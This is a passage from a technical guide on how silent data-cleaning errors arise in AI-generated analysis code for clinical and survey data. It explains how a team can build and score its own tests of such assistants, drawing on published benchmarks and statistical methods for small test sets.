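| N8 | Routine blood pressure check | no |

With the labels stored as true or false in a column named `label`, three lines count both kinds of mistake:

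```python
found  = notes["text"].str.contains("diabetes", case=False)
false_matches = (found & ~notes["label"]).sum()
missed = (~found & notes["label"]).sum()
```

The pattern matches 4 notes, but two of the matches are false (N2 and N3), and it misses two real cases (N4 and N7). Half of the resulting cohort would not have diabetes. The false and missed matches cancel out, so the count still equals the true total of 4, and the errors show up only when the results are compared with the labels for each note.

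| search | matches | false matches | missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "diabetes", exact case | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| "diabetes", any case | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| "diabet" or "t2dm", any case | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| the same, without notes containing "no history of" or "mother" | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last search removes both false matches, but it also misses N5, where "no history of" refers to a stroke. The best search depends on the study. A team that will read every selected record by hand can accept false matches, but one estimating how common diabetes is needs few false matches and few missed records.

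Published studies usually report the same information as precision, the share of matches that are right, and sensitivity (or recall), the share of real cases that the pattern finds. The case-insensitive search for "diabetes" scores 50% on both.

A realistic sample has to be much larger than eight, mainly because of the missed cases. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 notes describe people with diabetes, and a pattern finds 800 of them with no false matches. The other 200 are among the 9,200 unmatched notes. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about two missed cases, and about one such sample in nine would contain none, which would make the pattern look perfect. Reading only the matched notes cannot reveal a missed case. It also helps to test the final pattern on notes that nobody used while adjusting it, since it is easy to add exclusions until a small sample comes out right.

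### Numbers lost in conversion

As with dates, setting `errors="coerce"` makes pandas replace entries it cannot read as numbers with blanks. The example in the pandas documentation is the word "apple", but on a clinical table the entry is more likely to be a real result:

```python
hba1c = pd.to_numeric(df["hba1c"], errors="coerce").replace(0, float("nan"))
print(hba1c[df["age"] >= 65].mean())
```

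Six patients are 65 or over. P07 had no test, and the conversion erases P03's "<4.0", so the line averages four values and prints 7.68. With P03 set to 4.0, the mean of five values is 6.94. P03's true value is below 4.0, so the true mean of the five is below 6.94 and the printed figure is too high.

Erasing such entries always raises the mean, because only the lowest results carry a "<". If 80 of 100 patients on HIV treatment have a viral load of "<50", the sign of successful treatment, conversion leaves only the 20 patients with measurable virus. Replacing each such entry with the limit itself is common, but it is still a guess. The median avoids the guess when fewer than half the results are below the limit. For the five patients here, the median is 6.9 for any value of P03 under 4.0, but erasing P03 raises it to 7.5. This error leaves more blanks after conversion than before, and printing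 the original text of the new blanks shows what the line removed.

Decimal commas can also corrupt values. Some countries write 7.2 as "7,2", which becomes 72 if the assistant treats the comma as a thousands separator. The error can go unnoticed because many countries report HbA1c in millimoles per mole, and 72 mmol/mol is an ordinary result (equal to about 8.7%), although 72% would be absurd. Setting `decimal=","` when reading the file avoids the problem.

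Identifiers and codes can look like numbers too. Unless the script specifies column types, `read_csv()` infers them, and it reads patient "00417" as the number 417. If the laboratory's file contains even one identifier with a letter, pandas keeps that column as text, and joining the two tables stops with an error. The obvious repair, converting the numbers back to text, produces "417" instead of "00417", so the join runs but matches only patients whose numbers have no leading zeros. In a register of 30,000 patients numbered from 00001, it would lose a third of them, all from the earliest years. Reading the column with `dtype={"id": str}` preserves the zeros. It also protects very long identifiers, which pandas may otherwise round if the column contains a blank, and rounding can give two patients the same number.

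### Placeholder codes and mixed units

Leaving P07's zero in the data turns the mean of 8.7 into 5.8, as described earlier. Normal HbA1c is below 5.7% and the usual threshold for diabetes is 6.5%, so the mistake makes a poorly controlled group look almost healthy. A script can contain a line for the zero and still make this error:

```python
h = cohort["hba1c"].replace(0, float("nan"))
h = pd.to_numeric(h, errors="coerce")
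```

The column still holds text when the first line runs, and the text "0" is not equal to the number 0, so the line replaces nothing. The second line then creates the numeric zero. Swapping the two lines gives 8.7. A reviewer skimming the code could miss the error because the code appears to handle the placeholder. Checking the lowest value in the column after cleaning is more reliable, since an HbA1c of 0 is impossible.

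A range check cannot catch a placeholder that is also a possible answer. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, a 9 that means "not asked" looks like severe pain. An unexpected spike at one value may indicate a placeholder, but only the data dictionary can confirm it. The analyst can then mark 9 as missing in that column alone, for example with `na_values={"pain": [9]}` in `read_csv()`. Using `na_values=[9]` would also erase genuine 9s in every other column, such as a count of nine previous admissions.

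Pandas applies some rules of this kind by default. `read_csv()` treats "N/A", "NULL", "None" and similar entries as blanks. In an allergy column, "None" means the patient has no allergies, and turning it into a blank makes that patient look the same as one who was never asked. In versions before 3.0, converting a column with `astype(str)` turned blanks into the text "nan", so a later count of missing values returned zero. The same script can therefore report different amounts of missing data under different pandas versions.

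A single column can mix units. P06's HbA1c of 9.3% is 78 in mmol/mol. If one laboratory reported it that way, the cohort mean would be (8.1 + 78) / 2, or about 43. A reader used to percentages would reject that number, but one used to mmol/mol might accept it as a sign of good control, since 43 mmol/mol is about 6.1%, which is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. The two HbA1c scales barely overlap, so a histogram shows two separate groups and the script can convert the higher one. Body weights in kilograms and pounds do overlap, and a value of 150 could be either, so the analyst needs a column of units or, failing that, a comparison of averages by hospital.

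A shift that affects only part of a column is harder to see. Bendinelli and colleagues added 10 days to every 2016 booking lead time in the hotel table, and none of their models found the error. The models usually began with pandas' standard overview functions and then checked for negative numbers, extreme values and blanks. Those steps treat each column as a whole, but this error appears only when someone compares one year with another. A laboratory that changes its method in January would cause the same kind of shift in a table of test results.

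### Categories merged or reversed

Statistical models need numbers, so scripts often recode text answers:

```python
df["smoker"] = (df["smoker"] == "yes").astype(int)
```

P02's blank is not equal to "yes", so it becomes 0, the code for a non-smoker. The column then has no missing values and no record that there was one. Bendinelli and colleagues found a similar error in hotel data after blanking 70% of the entries for guests from Portugal in two of the years. The correct repair was to infer Portugal from the earlier data, but the models typically filled the blanks with a new category, "Other". Only GPT-4o made the correct repair, in a single run. In a patient table, inferring the value would often be unsafe too, and leaving it blank would be better than either inferring it or adding a category.

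Automatic numbering can reverse the meaning of a category. If a script converts a text column with `astype("category").cat.codes`, pandas numbers the values alphabetically, so "case" becomes 0 and "control" becomes 1. A model that treats 1 as having the disease will turn an odds ratio of 2 into 0.5, so a risk factor will appear protective. The levels "high", "low" and "medium" become 0, 1 and 2, which puts them out of order and distorts any trend. Missing values become −1, and a later average will include them. An assistant can introduce similar errors by guessing what existing numeric codes mean. The miscoded incomes in Nixon and colleagues' British data show how much one wrong label can change a regression's results.

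The remedy is to keep the original column, write the new codes to a second one, and count every combination of old and new values with `groupby(["old", "new"], dropna=False).size()`. For the smoking example, the output would show that one blank became a 0.

### How often these errors occur in generated code

Published classifications of errors provide limited information about this, partly because some include only crashes. *BioDSA-1K* (2025), a test of agents on biomedical research tasks, groups code errors by the type of Python exception. A script that uses a column's old name after a join has renamed it raises a `KeyError`, which the scheme classifies as misuse of variables. If the agent then repairs the script by choosing the wrong column, the script no longer raises that exception, and the scheme does not record the new error.

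Yang and colleagues also looked at code that ran. They followed each multi-step task to the first step that failed, and counted 60 crashes and 167 outputs that differed from the reference. One of them then examined 50 of the 167. In 23 cases the code was correct after all and differed only in some trivial way, such as printing a result instead of storing it. The other 27 were real errors:

| cause | cases |
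|---|---|
| the request had several plausible meanings | 11 |
| the model made a wrong assumption about the data | 10 |
| the model misread a clear request | 6 |

If the sample is representative, about 90 of the 167 (plausibly between roughly 70 and 110) were real silent errors, which would mean that silent errors outnumbered crashes. The counts are small and rest on one person's judgement. The causes also do not match the mechanisms above one to one, since an ambiguous request can lead to either a wrong join or a wrong pattern.

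The 10 wrong assumptions are the closest match. Working from the first ten rows of each table, the models wrote filters that did not fit values further down. Half of the crashes in the published breakdown (25 of 50) had a similar origin, in what Yang and colleagues call unsafe operations, such as ignoring missing values or assuming that a column is uniform. The same missing information about the data can therefore cause a crash or a silent error. For example, an unexpected "<4.0" in row 11 stops a script that uses `to_numeric()` with its default setting, but a script that sets `errors="coerce"` turns it into a missing value without a message.

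Letting a model scan the whole table before it writes code helps unevenly. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 306 data-preparation tasks from a training series for analysts, covering fields such as retail, sport and education. In 112 of them, the input data was irregular. About a third of those 112 had values of one type in several formats, about a third marked missing values in more than one way, and a fifth spelled the same name differently. Xu and colleagues rewrote the requests to remove ambiguity and gave them to ten models. Each model wrote its code once from a small sample of rows and once after running its own script to examine the full tables.

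Examining the tables raised the accuracy of GPT-5.1-Codex, a late-2025 model and the best in the test, by 10 percentage points to 85.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4 points, and six other models gained 2 or less. Two weaker models, DevStral 2 and GPT-4o, lost 3 and 5 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models misread partial clues in the summary and then clean too much. Examining the tables helped most consistently with faulty column headings, which are easy to fix once a model detects them. Mixed formats, variant spellings and inconsistent markers for missing values were harder to fix because they take many forms and may affect only a few rows.

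## Building test tasks with a trustworthy reference answer

A team has to build its own test to find out how often its assistant makes such errors, because published results come from other data and often from older models. Each task needs a request, a dataset with its dictionary, and a reference answer with the code that produced it. The team has to choose the data, write the tasks, settle on the reference analysis, and decide how much guidance to give in the prompt and how many tasks to include.

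### Choosing the data and the source of the reference

The test data should be as untidy as real records, and they must include cases where a correct script and a faulty one give different results. If no patient is exactly 65, `age > 65` and `age >= 65` give the same count, so the test cannot detect that a script used the wrong one.

Ideally, different mistakes also give different answers. In the eight-patient table, the strict inequality and a careless `dropna()` gave the same result. Adding a ninth patient, aged 70, with code E11.9, an HbA1c of 6.0 and a blank under `smoker`, separates them:

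| script | patients | mean HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 4 | 7.8 |
| `age > 65` | 3 | 7.65 |
| `dropna()` first | 2 | 9.3 |

The reference answer can come from several places:

| source | realism | privacy | cost | risk that the model has seen the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| published study with code | high | few problems if the data are open | low, unless the results are hard to reproduce | high |
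| the team's own finished study | highest | the data agreement limits which assistants the team can test | moderate, mostly for rechecking | low before publication |
| synthetic data with known truth | depends on how untidy the team makes them | no real patients | moderate | low if the data are new |
| questions each built around one known error | low | no real patients if the table is invented | low per question | low if unpublished |

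Published studies offer realistic questions, but their numbers can be hard to reproduce. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* compared 150 published studies with attempts to repeat them. In 21% of cases, the new cohort was less than half or more than twice the size of the original. One study of the lung disease COPD required more than one confirming test result but did not make clear whether the tests had to come before or after the diagnosis. A published count is therefore a safe reference only if the team can reproduce it with the study's code and the same version of the data.

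Published studies also carry the highest risk of contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. An assistant trained on a study's code can repeat its filters without working them out, so its score will overstate how well it handles new data. An agent with web access can look the paper up. Changing the task helps. If the team moves the age limit from 65 to 70 or removes a random tenth of the patients, no paper contains the correct answer. Wu and colleagues also tested the model's memory directly in their eye-clinic study.

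Another protection is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute data and tasks, and NIST will report how leading models perform on them. A hospital can get some of this protection by keeping its tasks unpublished and testing only through services that do not train on what users send.

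A team that writes a program to generate synthetic patients knows the correct answers without analysing the data. For example, it can record which patients had no blood test before it turns their results into zeros. But the data will contain only the faults that somebody thought of. Questions built around one known error have the same limit. They show which mistakes an assistant makes, but they are weak evidence about how it handles a full analysis, in which many decisions interact. For most teams, the best test set probably consists mainly of a few of their own finished studies, with single-error questions added for the mistakes that worry them most.

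### Fixing the reference and writing the prompt

The team should finalize the reference answer before anyone runs the assistant, or the assistant's answers may influence it. Two analysts can independently follow the same analysis plan and then compare results. If their results differ, either one of them has made a mistake or the plan is ambiguous, and both problems are worth finding before the test. The reference should list the selected patients as well as their count, because the count can be right even when the wrong patients were selected.

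PrepBench, the data-preparation test by Xu and colleagues, shows how to build tasks from a source that supplies tables, instructions and correct outputs but no usable code. An agent wrote code for each task, compared the result with the correct output and revised the code until the two matched. This worked for 57.3% of the tasks, and people debugged the code for the rest.

GPT-5.1 then rewrote each request to remove ambiguity. To check the new wording, Xu and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.1-Codex without the correct output. When the resulting table was wrong, a person decided whether the cause was remaining ambiguity, irregular data or a model mistake, and only ambiguity led to another rewrite.

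This procedure may favour some models. GPT-5.1-Codex helped decide when a request was clear enough, and it later scored highest on those requests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that materials made with an LLM could give related models an advantage. A team that uses an assistant to write its reference code should therefore not test models from the same family, or at least have a person rework the tasks.

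The prompt must state every choice that the assistant cannot find out for itself. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates details that an agent can discover as it works, such as file and column names, from choices it cannot discover, such as thresholds, methods and covariates (the variables an analysis adjusts for). In the eight-patient table, an assistant can see that the diagnosis codes contain dots, but not that a zero means "test not done".

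The team can quote that rule in the prompt or leave it in the data dictionary, supplied as a separate file. Quoting it tests whether the assistant applies the rule. Leaving it in the dictionary also tests whether the assistant looks for it, which is closer to ordinary use. Running the same task both ways shows whether the assistant fails to find the rule or fails to apply it. The eye-clinic study compared three levels of guidance.

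### Separating an ambiguous request from a wrong answer

Some answers look wrong because the request was ambiguous and the model correctly answered a different reading of it. Xu and colleagues catalogued the ambiguities in PrepBench's original requests. Nearly half (48.5%) concerned how to carry out an operation, including 21.6% about boundaries, such as whether "$100+" covers an order of exactly $100. Another 34.7% involved undefined concepts, such as "recent records". The remaining 16.8% concerned which column or table the request referred to. These were the least common but often the most damaging, because a wrong join key affects every later step.

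One remedy is to list the acceptable answers in advance. Suppose the request is "How many older patients have diabetes?" On the original eight-patient table, at least three answers are defensible:

| reading | patients | count |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, type 2 | P02, P06, P07 | 3 |
| over 65, type 2 | P06, P07 | 2 |
| 65 or over, type 1 or type 2 | P02, P05, P06, P07 | 4 |

A list of numbers is not enough, however, because the faulty "not under 65" script also returns 4 by including P04. To distinguish this error from the third reading, the test must require the assistant to report the definition it used and the patients it selected.

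The other remedy is to reward the assistant for asking clarifying questions. In large tests, another LLM usually answers them. In PrepBench, the simulated user has a list of each request's known ambiguities and the intended meaning of each. It answers questions about specific points and refuses requests for the solution. PrepBench limits the number of questions to two and a half times the number of ambiguities and penalises irrelevant questions, so an assistant gains nothing by asking about everything.

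The results for GPT-5.1-Codex show how much of the apparent error came from the requests:

| what the model received | correct outputs |
|---|---|
| original request, no questions allowed | about 30% |
| original request, questions allowed | 54.9% |
| request rewritten to remove ambiguity | 85.3% |

Asking questions closed less than half the gap. The ten models were worst at detecting ambiguity about how to match tables, because they often treated their own choice of join key as the intended one. The quality of the questions mattered more than the number. DevStral 2 used more than 95% of its question allowance and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25.

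PrepBench also tests a third skill separately, by giving models the correct code and asking them to turn it into a diagram of steps that a non-programmer can check. GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded in 67.7% of tasks, and most failures across the models were diagrams that would not run. A hospital team may not need diagrams, but it can also test skills separately, by giving an assistant a vague and a precise version of the same task. Better instructions will help if the assistant fails only on the vague version, but probably won't if it fails on both.

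In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a similar simulated user in ConDABench, a test of 1,420 questions drawn from published articles with public data. This user can read the reference code but not the final answer. If an assistant asks what counts as a "low-budget" film, the user looks up the threshold in the code and replies "$1,000,000". If the assistant guesses, the conversation ends, whether or not the guess was right.

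The highest-scoring model in that test, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, asked for clarification in only about 3% of conversations. It may have inferred most of the missing details, or many of the requests may have needed no clarification. A score based on final answers cannot distinguish these explanations, so a team that cares about ambiguity should also record whether the assistant asked a question or stated its assumption.

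### Errors in the reference itself

ConDABench shows how errors enter a reference even when its makers check for them. An LLM extracted 2,398 questions and answers from articles. A second LLM wrote code for each question without seeing the answer, and a third compared the code's result with the extracted answer and sent back hints. Dutta and colleagues discarded the questions that never reached a match, leaving 1,420. For most of the discarded questions, the article's statement did not follow from the data, or someone had updated the data since publication.

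Human experts then checked 275 of the remaining questions and found that 92.73% needed no correction. About 7% of the references were therefore faulty, or roughly 5% to 11% allowing for sampling error. In one case, an article reported that Afghanistan had the highest death rate from indoor air pollution in 1990. The Solomon Islands had the highest rate in the data, but the reference code deleted them and so returned Afghanistan. Code can therefore match a published answer and still be wrong, so someone has to read every filter.

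If 7% of the reference answers were wrong, a test of 60 tasks would contain about four wrong references, and an assistant that made no mistakes would appear to have made about four.

Another common fault is a request that leaves out part of the reference analysis. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a program that uses an LLM to find contradictions among a task's request, reference code, scoring script and software set-up. They ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed several times. BenchGuard found 12 defects that the creators later confirmed. In one task, the request named a file of heart recordings, but the reference code read a different file.

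BIXBench, a bioinformatics test, gives a better measure of what such an audit misses because experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks independently. They had revised 17 of them, in which Tu and colleagues counted 24 separate problems. In 21 of these, the request lacked a necessary detail. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 problems exactly (83.3%), and the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). An LLM judged whether each finding matched the experts' correction. When two other models each acted as judge, the five-model total fell to 19 and 17, although a manual check found no errors among the original matches.

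The defects resemble the cohort errors that assistants make. In one task, the request was for the correlation between gene length and average expression, but the reference code first removed some genes with a filter that was not in the request. In another, the request was for a comparison of patients and controls, but the reference also adjusted for sex. A third reference silently dropped two samples. All five models reported the omission, but the expert reviewers had not. An assistant that followed any of these requests exactly could have failed the task.

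Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a reference analysis come to see their own choices as obvious. If so, a team that uses its own finished study is especially likely to do this, and someone who did not work on the study should compare the request with the code.

An LLM audit can cheaply supplement that reading. Checking the 50 BIXBench tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The models produced 383 findings, including many duplicates and trivial complaints, and 272 matched no expert correction. Reviewing those 272 took less than an hour and uncovered five more probable contradictions. The audit requires only code and instructions, not patient records, so a hospital may be able to use a stronger model for it than its data agreement allows for the analysis.

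Correcting a benchmark's tasks can raise or lower scores. After ScienceAgentBench corrected its tasks, the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while a specially trained version's score on a more lenient measure fell from 43.1% to 41.2%. A team that rechecks only the tasks its assistant failed can only raise the score, because it will never find the wrong reference answers that the assistant happened to match. It should also recheck a sample of the passed tasks.

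### How many tasks

Suppose an assistant completes 60 tasks with no errors. If its true error rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% at an error rate of 4.9%, and it is lower at higher error rates. The test therefore rules out error rates above about 4.9% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for small clinical studies in which no patient has a side effect. After *n* cases with no events, the upper limit is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They also use it in reverse, to find how many cases a study needs:

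| independent tasks, no errors | highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single error in 60 tasks raises the limit to about 7.7%. When no errors are found, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for a quick estimate: divide 3 by the number of cases, which gives 5% for 60 tasks. It also advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the events. This applies to silent errors because a test that compares only patient counts can find no errors in 60 tasks even when several cohorts contain the wrong people.

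The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when no errors are observed. It estimates the uncertainty from the observed error rate, so it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Running each task several times does not solve the problem. Twenty tasks run three times each give 60 results, but an assistant that misreads a request once will often misread it again. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in LLMs, gives as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Here, *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Dividing the 60 results by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks they are worth:

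| correlation between runs | design effect | equivalent independent tasks | limit after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 13.9% |

When no run fails, the team cannot estimate the correlation between runs of the same task, because all the results are the same. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) had this problem in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, where 2,424 children received 10,249 dental treatments with no related side effects. They reported the upper limit on the side-effect rate for several assumed correlations, and it rose from 0.035% with no correlation to 0.148% with complete correlation. For a test of an assistant, the cautious choice is to assume complete correlation and count tasks rather than runs.

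In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs make estimates of the first more precise, but they help with the second only up to a point because they add no new questions.

Tasks can also depend on each other when they share a table. If an assistant misses the placeholder zero in one dataset, it may get all ten questions about that dataset wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating uncertainty from groups of related questions, and notes that a group whose scores are perfectly correlated counts as a single observation. Six datasets with ten questions each may therefore provide much less information than 60 independent tasks.

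Comparing two assistants takes more tasks than testing one. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy requires roughly 430 tasks per assistant, by a standard sample-size calculation of the kind that the Python library *evalci* (2026) automates. Giving both assistants the same tasks usually reduces this number, because they tend to fail the same ones. Even so, 60 tasks are too few to rank two good assistants, though they are enough to identify a poor one.

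### Choosing tasks by consequence

A test that mirrors everyday use would consist mostly of easy requests. Suppose 95% of a team's requests are simple summaries and plots, and 5% define a study cohort. A proportional sample of 60 tasks would include only three cohort definitions. If the assistant got all three right, its true error rate on them could still be as high as 63%. A wrong cohort changes every number in the paper, so these errors matter more than a wrong axis on an exploratory plot, which wastes a few minutes.

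The team should test more of the tasks where errors would do the most harm, such as selecting patients for a cohort, joining tables, choosing denominators and handling placeholder codes. For example, the test set could contain 30 cohort tasks and 30 ordinary ones. If the assistant made no errors on the cohort tasks, the team could be 95% confident that its error rate on such tasks is below 9.5%.

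The combined score then no longer describes everyday use. If the assistant makes three errors on the 30 cohort tasks and none on the others, its raw error rate is 5%, but its error rate weighted by how often each kind of request occurs is 0.5%. Reporting only the weighted figure would hide that one cohort in ten was wrong, so a team should report the two kinds of task separately.

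## Scoring the output against the reference

An error rate depends on what the team counts as an error. The team can compare an assistant's output with the reference at five levels: whether the code ran, whether the output has the requested format, whether it contains the right patients, whether each cell matches, and whether the final estimate matches. An output that passes at one level can fail at any of the others.

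Suppose the task is to return the cohort from the eight-patient table and its mean HbA1c as a number. Six faulty scripts would score as follows. The "cells" column covers only patients in both the output and the reference.

| fault in the script | runs | format | patients | cells | mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| averages a column stored as text | no | – | – | – | – |
| returns the mean as the text "8.7%" | yes | wrong | right | right | right |
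| uses `age > 65` | yes | right | wrong | right | wrong (9.3) |
| drops patients without a test | yes | right | wrong | right | right (8.7) |
| leaves the zero in | yes | right | right | wrong | wrong (5.8) |
| turns P02's blank under `smoker` into "no" | yes | right | right | wrong | right (8.7) |

Checking that the code ran catches only the first fault. A format check catches the second, which is the least serious because the underlying analysis is correct. The fourth and sixth scripts return the right mean, so a test that checks only the final estimate would pass both. But the fourth reports 2 patients instead of 3, and the sixth would give a wrong answer if someone used the same table to count non-smokers. Wu and colleagues recommend scoring each stage of an analysis separately, so that a good result in one can't hide a failure in another.

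Partial credit can also mislead. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, ran a coding agent on five software repairs, each with its own set of hidden tests. On average the agent passed 80% of the tests for a task, but it fully solved only one task in five. A programmer can see which tests failed and fix the code, but a researcher with a table that is 80% right usually doesn't know which values are wrong.

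### One attempt or several

Since answers can vary between runs, a test also has to specify how many attempts count. The usual measures are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the standard way to estimate pass@k. The tester makes *n* attempts, counts the number *c* that are right, and calculates

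pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. If 3 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 30%. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts from the ten, and 35 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. The chance that all three are right is 1 in 120.

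In the pass@k formula, *n* must be the number of separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe software that uses the number of tests applied to one attempt. An agent that made one attempt and failed 6 of 10 tests would get a pass@5 of 98%. One that failed 3 of 5 tests would get 100%, although its only attempt also failed.

Even when calculated properly, pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A programmer can use a good test suite to discard the failures, but a researcher who asks for a patient count three times and gets 2, 3 and 4 has no such test, because it would require already knowing the correct count.

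Taking the most common answer from several attempts can still select the wrong code. Suppose an assistant writes `age > 65` in 60% of its attempts and the correct `age >= 65` in 30%. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 97%, but the most common answer is probably the wrong one, and more attempts make that error more likely. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses the term "identifiability gap" for the difference between the problems a model can solve and those where a user can pick out the solution. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already measured this gap. With enough attempts, a correct answer turned up for more than 95% of problems, but voting and other ways of choosing an answer stopped improving before 100 attempts.

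For clinical analysis, pass@1 is therefore less misleading than pass@k with a higher *k*. Jiang and colleagues make the same argument about coding agents, which people run once and need to work. Their proposed replacement, reliability@k, keeps the pass@k formula and corrects only its inputs, so with *k* above 1 it still counts a task as solved if one of several attempts succeeds. Pass@k can still help diagnose a problem. If pass@1 is low and pass@10 is high, the model can write the right analysis, and clearer instructions may get it to do so more often.

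### RRBench, a test that compares cells

RRBench, a benchmark by Nixon and colleagues at University College London, uses cell-level scoring. Its 20 tasks require a total of 102 variables from Next Steps, the British study described earlier. Some tasks require combining data from several rounds of the survey into one variable, such as sex. Others require a separate variable for income or body mass index (BMI), for example, at each age.

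For each task, an agent received the raw data files, a file with the names and labels of the variables and their codes, and a prompt detailing the rules for deriving each variable. It then wrote and ran an R script that produced a dataset. Experienced researchers prepared the reference dataset, and a second person reviewed the code. Eight open-weight models, all small enough to run on a good laptop or desktop computer, attempted each task three times.

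A program then compared each output with the reference:

- Completeness is the share of the expected variables that the output contains.
- Correctness is the share of those variables that match the reference. A categorical variable matches if at least 95% of its cells are identical. A numerical one matches if its normalised root mean square error (the typical size of the differences, relative to the scale of the variable) is below 0.0001.
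- Multiplying the two gives the share of all expected variables that are both present and correct.
- A task is fully completed only if every variable in it is present and correct.

| model | completeness | correctness | product | tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 86.2% | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.3% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 79.3% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
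| Devstral Small 2 24B | 97.1% | 76.4% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 98.0% | 75.3% | 73.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.7% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% | 55.1% | 52.6% | 38.3% |

The models that produced valid output differ little in completeness. Ministral produced 95.4% of the variables, but only slightly more than half of those were correct. The eighth model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced no valid output. Nixon and colleagues found that it could not reliably format its replies as the agent software required, so its score of zero is not evidence of how well it can prepare data.

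The last column is an average over three attempts, which makes it an estimate of pass@1. The published results for each task also show how many tasks a model completed at least once, which is pass@3, and how many it completed every time:

| model | all three attempts | average attempt | at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 53% | 70% |
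| Ministral 3 14B | 20% | 38% | 50% |

Qwen3.5-9B is as good as GPT-OSS-20B by pass@3. But GPT-OSS-20B completed 10 of the 20 tasks on every attempt, while Qwen3.5-9B completed only 6, and this consistency matters more to someone who will run the agent once.

Success depended heavily on the variable. All seven working models completed the language and region tasks in every attempt, and together they failed only one of 21 attempts on each of sex, ethnicity, sexuality and BMI. No model completed the housing tenure task. The models completed the young person's education in 3 of 21 attempts, occupational class and current course of study in 5 each, and household income and the parents' economic activity in 6 each.

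Nixon and colleagues' explanation is that BMI has nearly the same definition everywhere, so it appears many times in models' training data, whereas the housing tenure categories are specific to this survey and a model can learn them only from the labels it is given. Tasks with longer prompts, which mostly meant more labels, had lower success rates (correlation −0.75). With 20 tasks, it is hard to separate the effects of prompt length and variable complexity. A hospital's equivalent of housing tenure would be a locally defined column, such as a ward's own triage category, and a high score on age, sex and BMI would be weak evidence of how well a model handles it.

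### Shorter prompts and missing values

The models also attempted the tasks with a short prompt that named the required variables and their categories but left out the rules for deriving them. In a separate calculation, Nixon and colleagues excluded missing values from the comparison. Both changes had a large effect on the best model, Gemma 4 31B:

| prompt | missing values | correctness | tasks fully completed |
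|---|---|---|---|
| detailed | included | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| detailed | excluded | 94.4% | 86.7% |
| short | included | 63.1% | 48.3% |
| short | excluded | 76.5% | 58.3% |

With the short prompt, some mismatches probably came from reasonable rules that differed from the reference's, and a cell comparison can't distinguish these from mistakes.

Excluding missing values raised every model's correctness and changed their ranking. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 61.7% of tasks completed to 88.3%, which moved it ahead of Gemma. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to code missing answers. According to *Next Steps*, a data guide from the Centre for Longitudinal Studies, negative numbers in this survey usually stand for different kinds of missing answer, such as "don't know", "refused" and "not applicable".

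Some of these disagreements are harmless. If a script records a refusal as "not applicable", most analyses will leave that person out either way. Others are serious, because a missing answer becomes a value or a value becomes missing. A comparison that skips every cell missing in the reference ignores both kinds. It is safer to score them separately, first checking whether the same cells are missing in both tables and then whether the reasons agree.

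### From wrong cells to a wrong estimate

Ministral's miscoded incomes, described earlier, were an error of the serious kind, because people whose answer was "not applicable" entered the analysis as if they had reported an income. To find out what such errors do to a result, Nixon and colleagues ran six simple regressions on the reference data and on the data from the best and worst working models. Each compared two groups on BMI or on income at age 32, with no other variables. Gemma's data gave the same estimates as the reference in all six. Ministral's gave these (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

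| outcome | comparison | reference | Ministral 3 14B |
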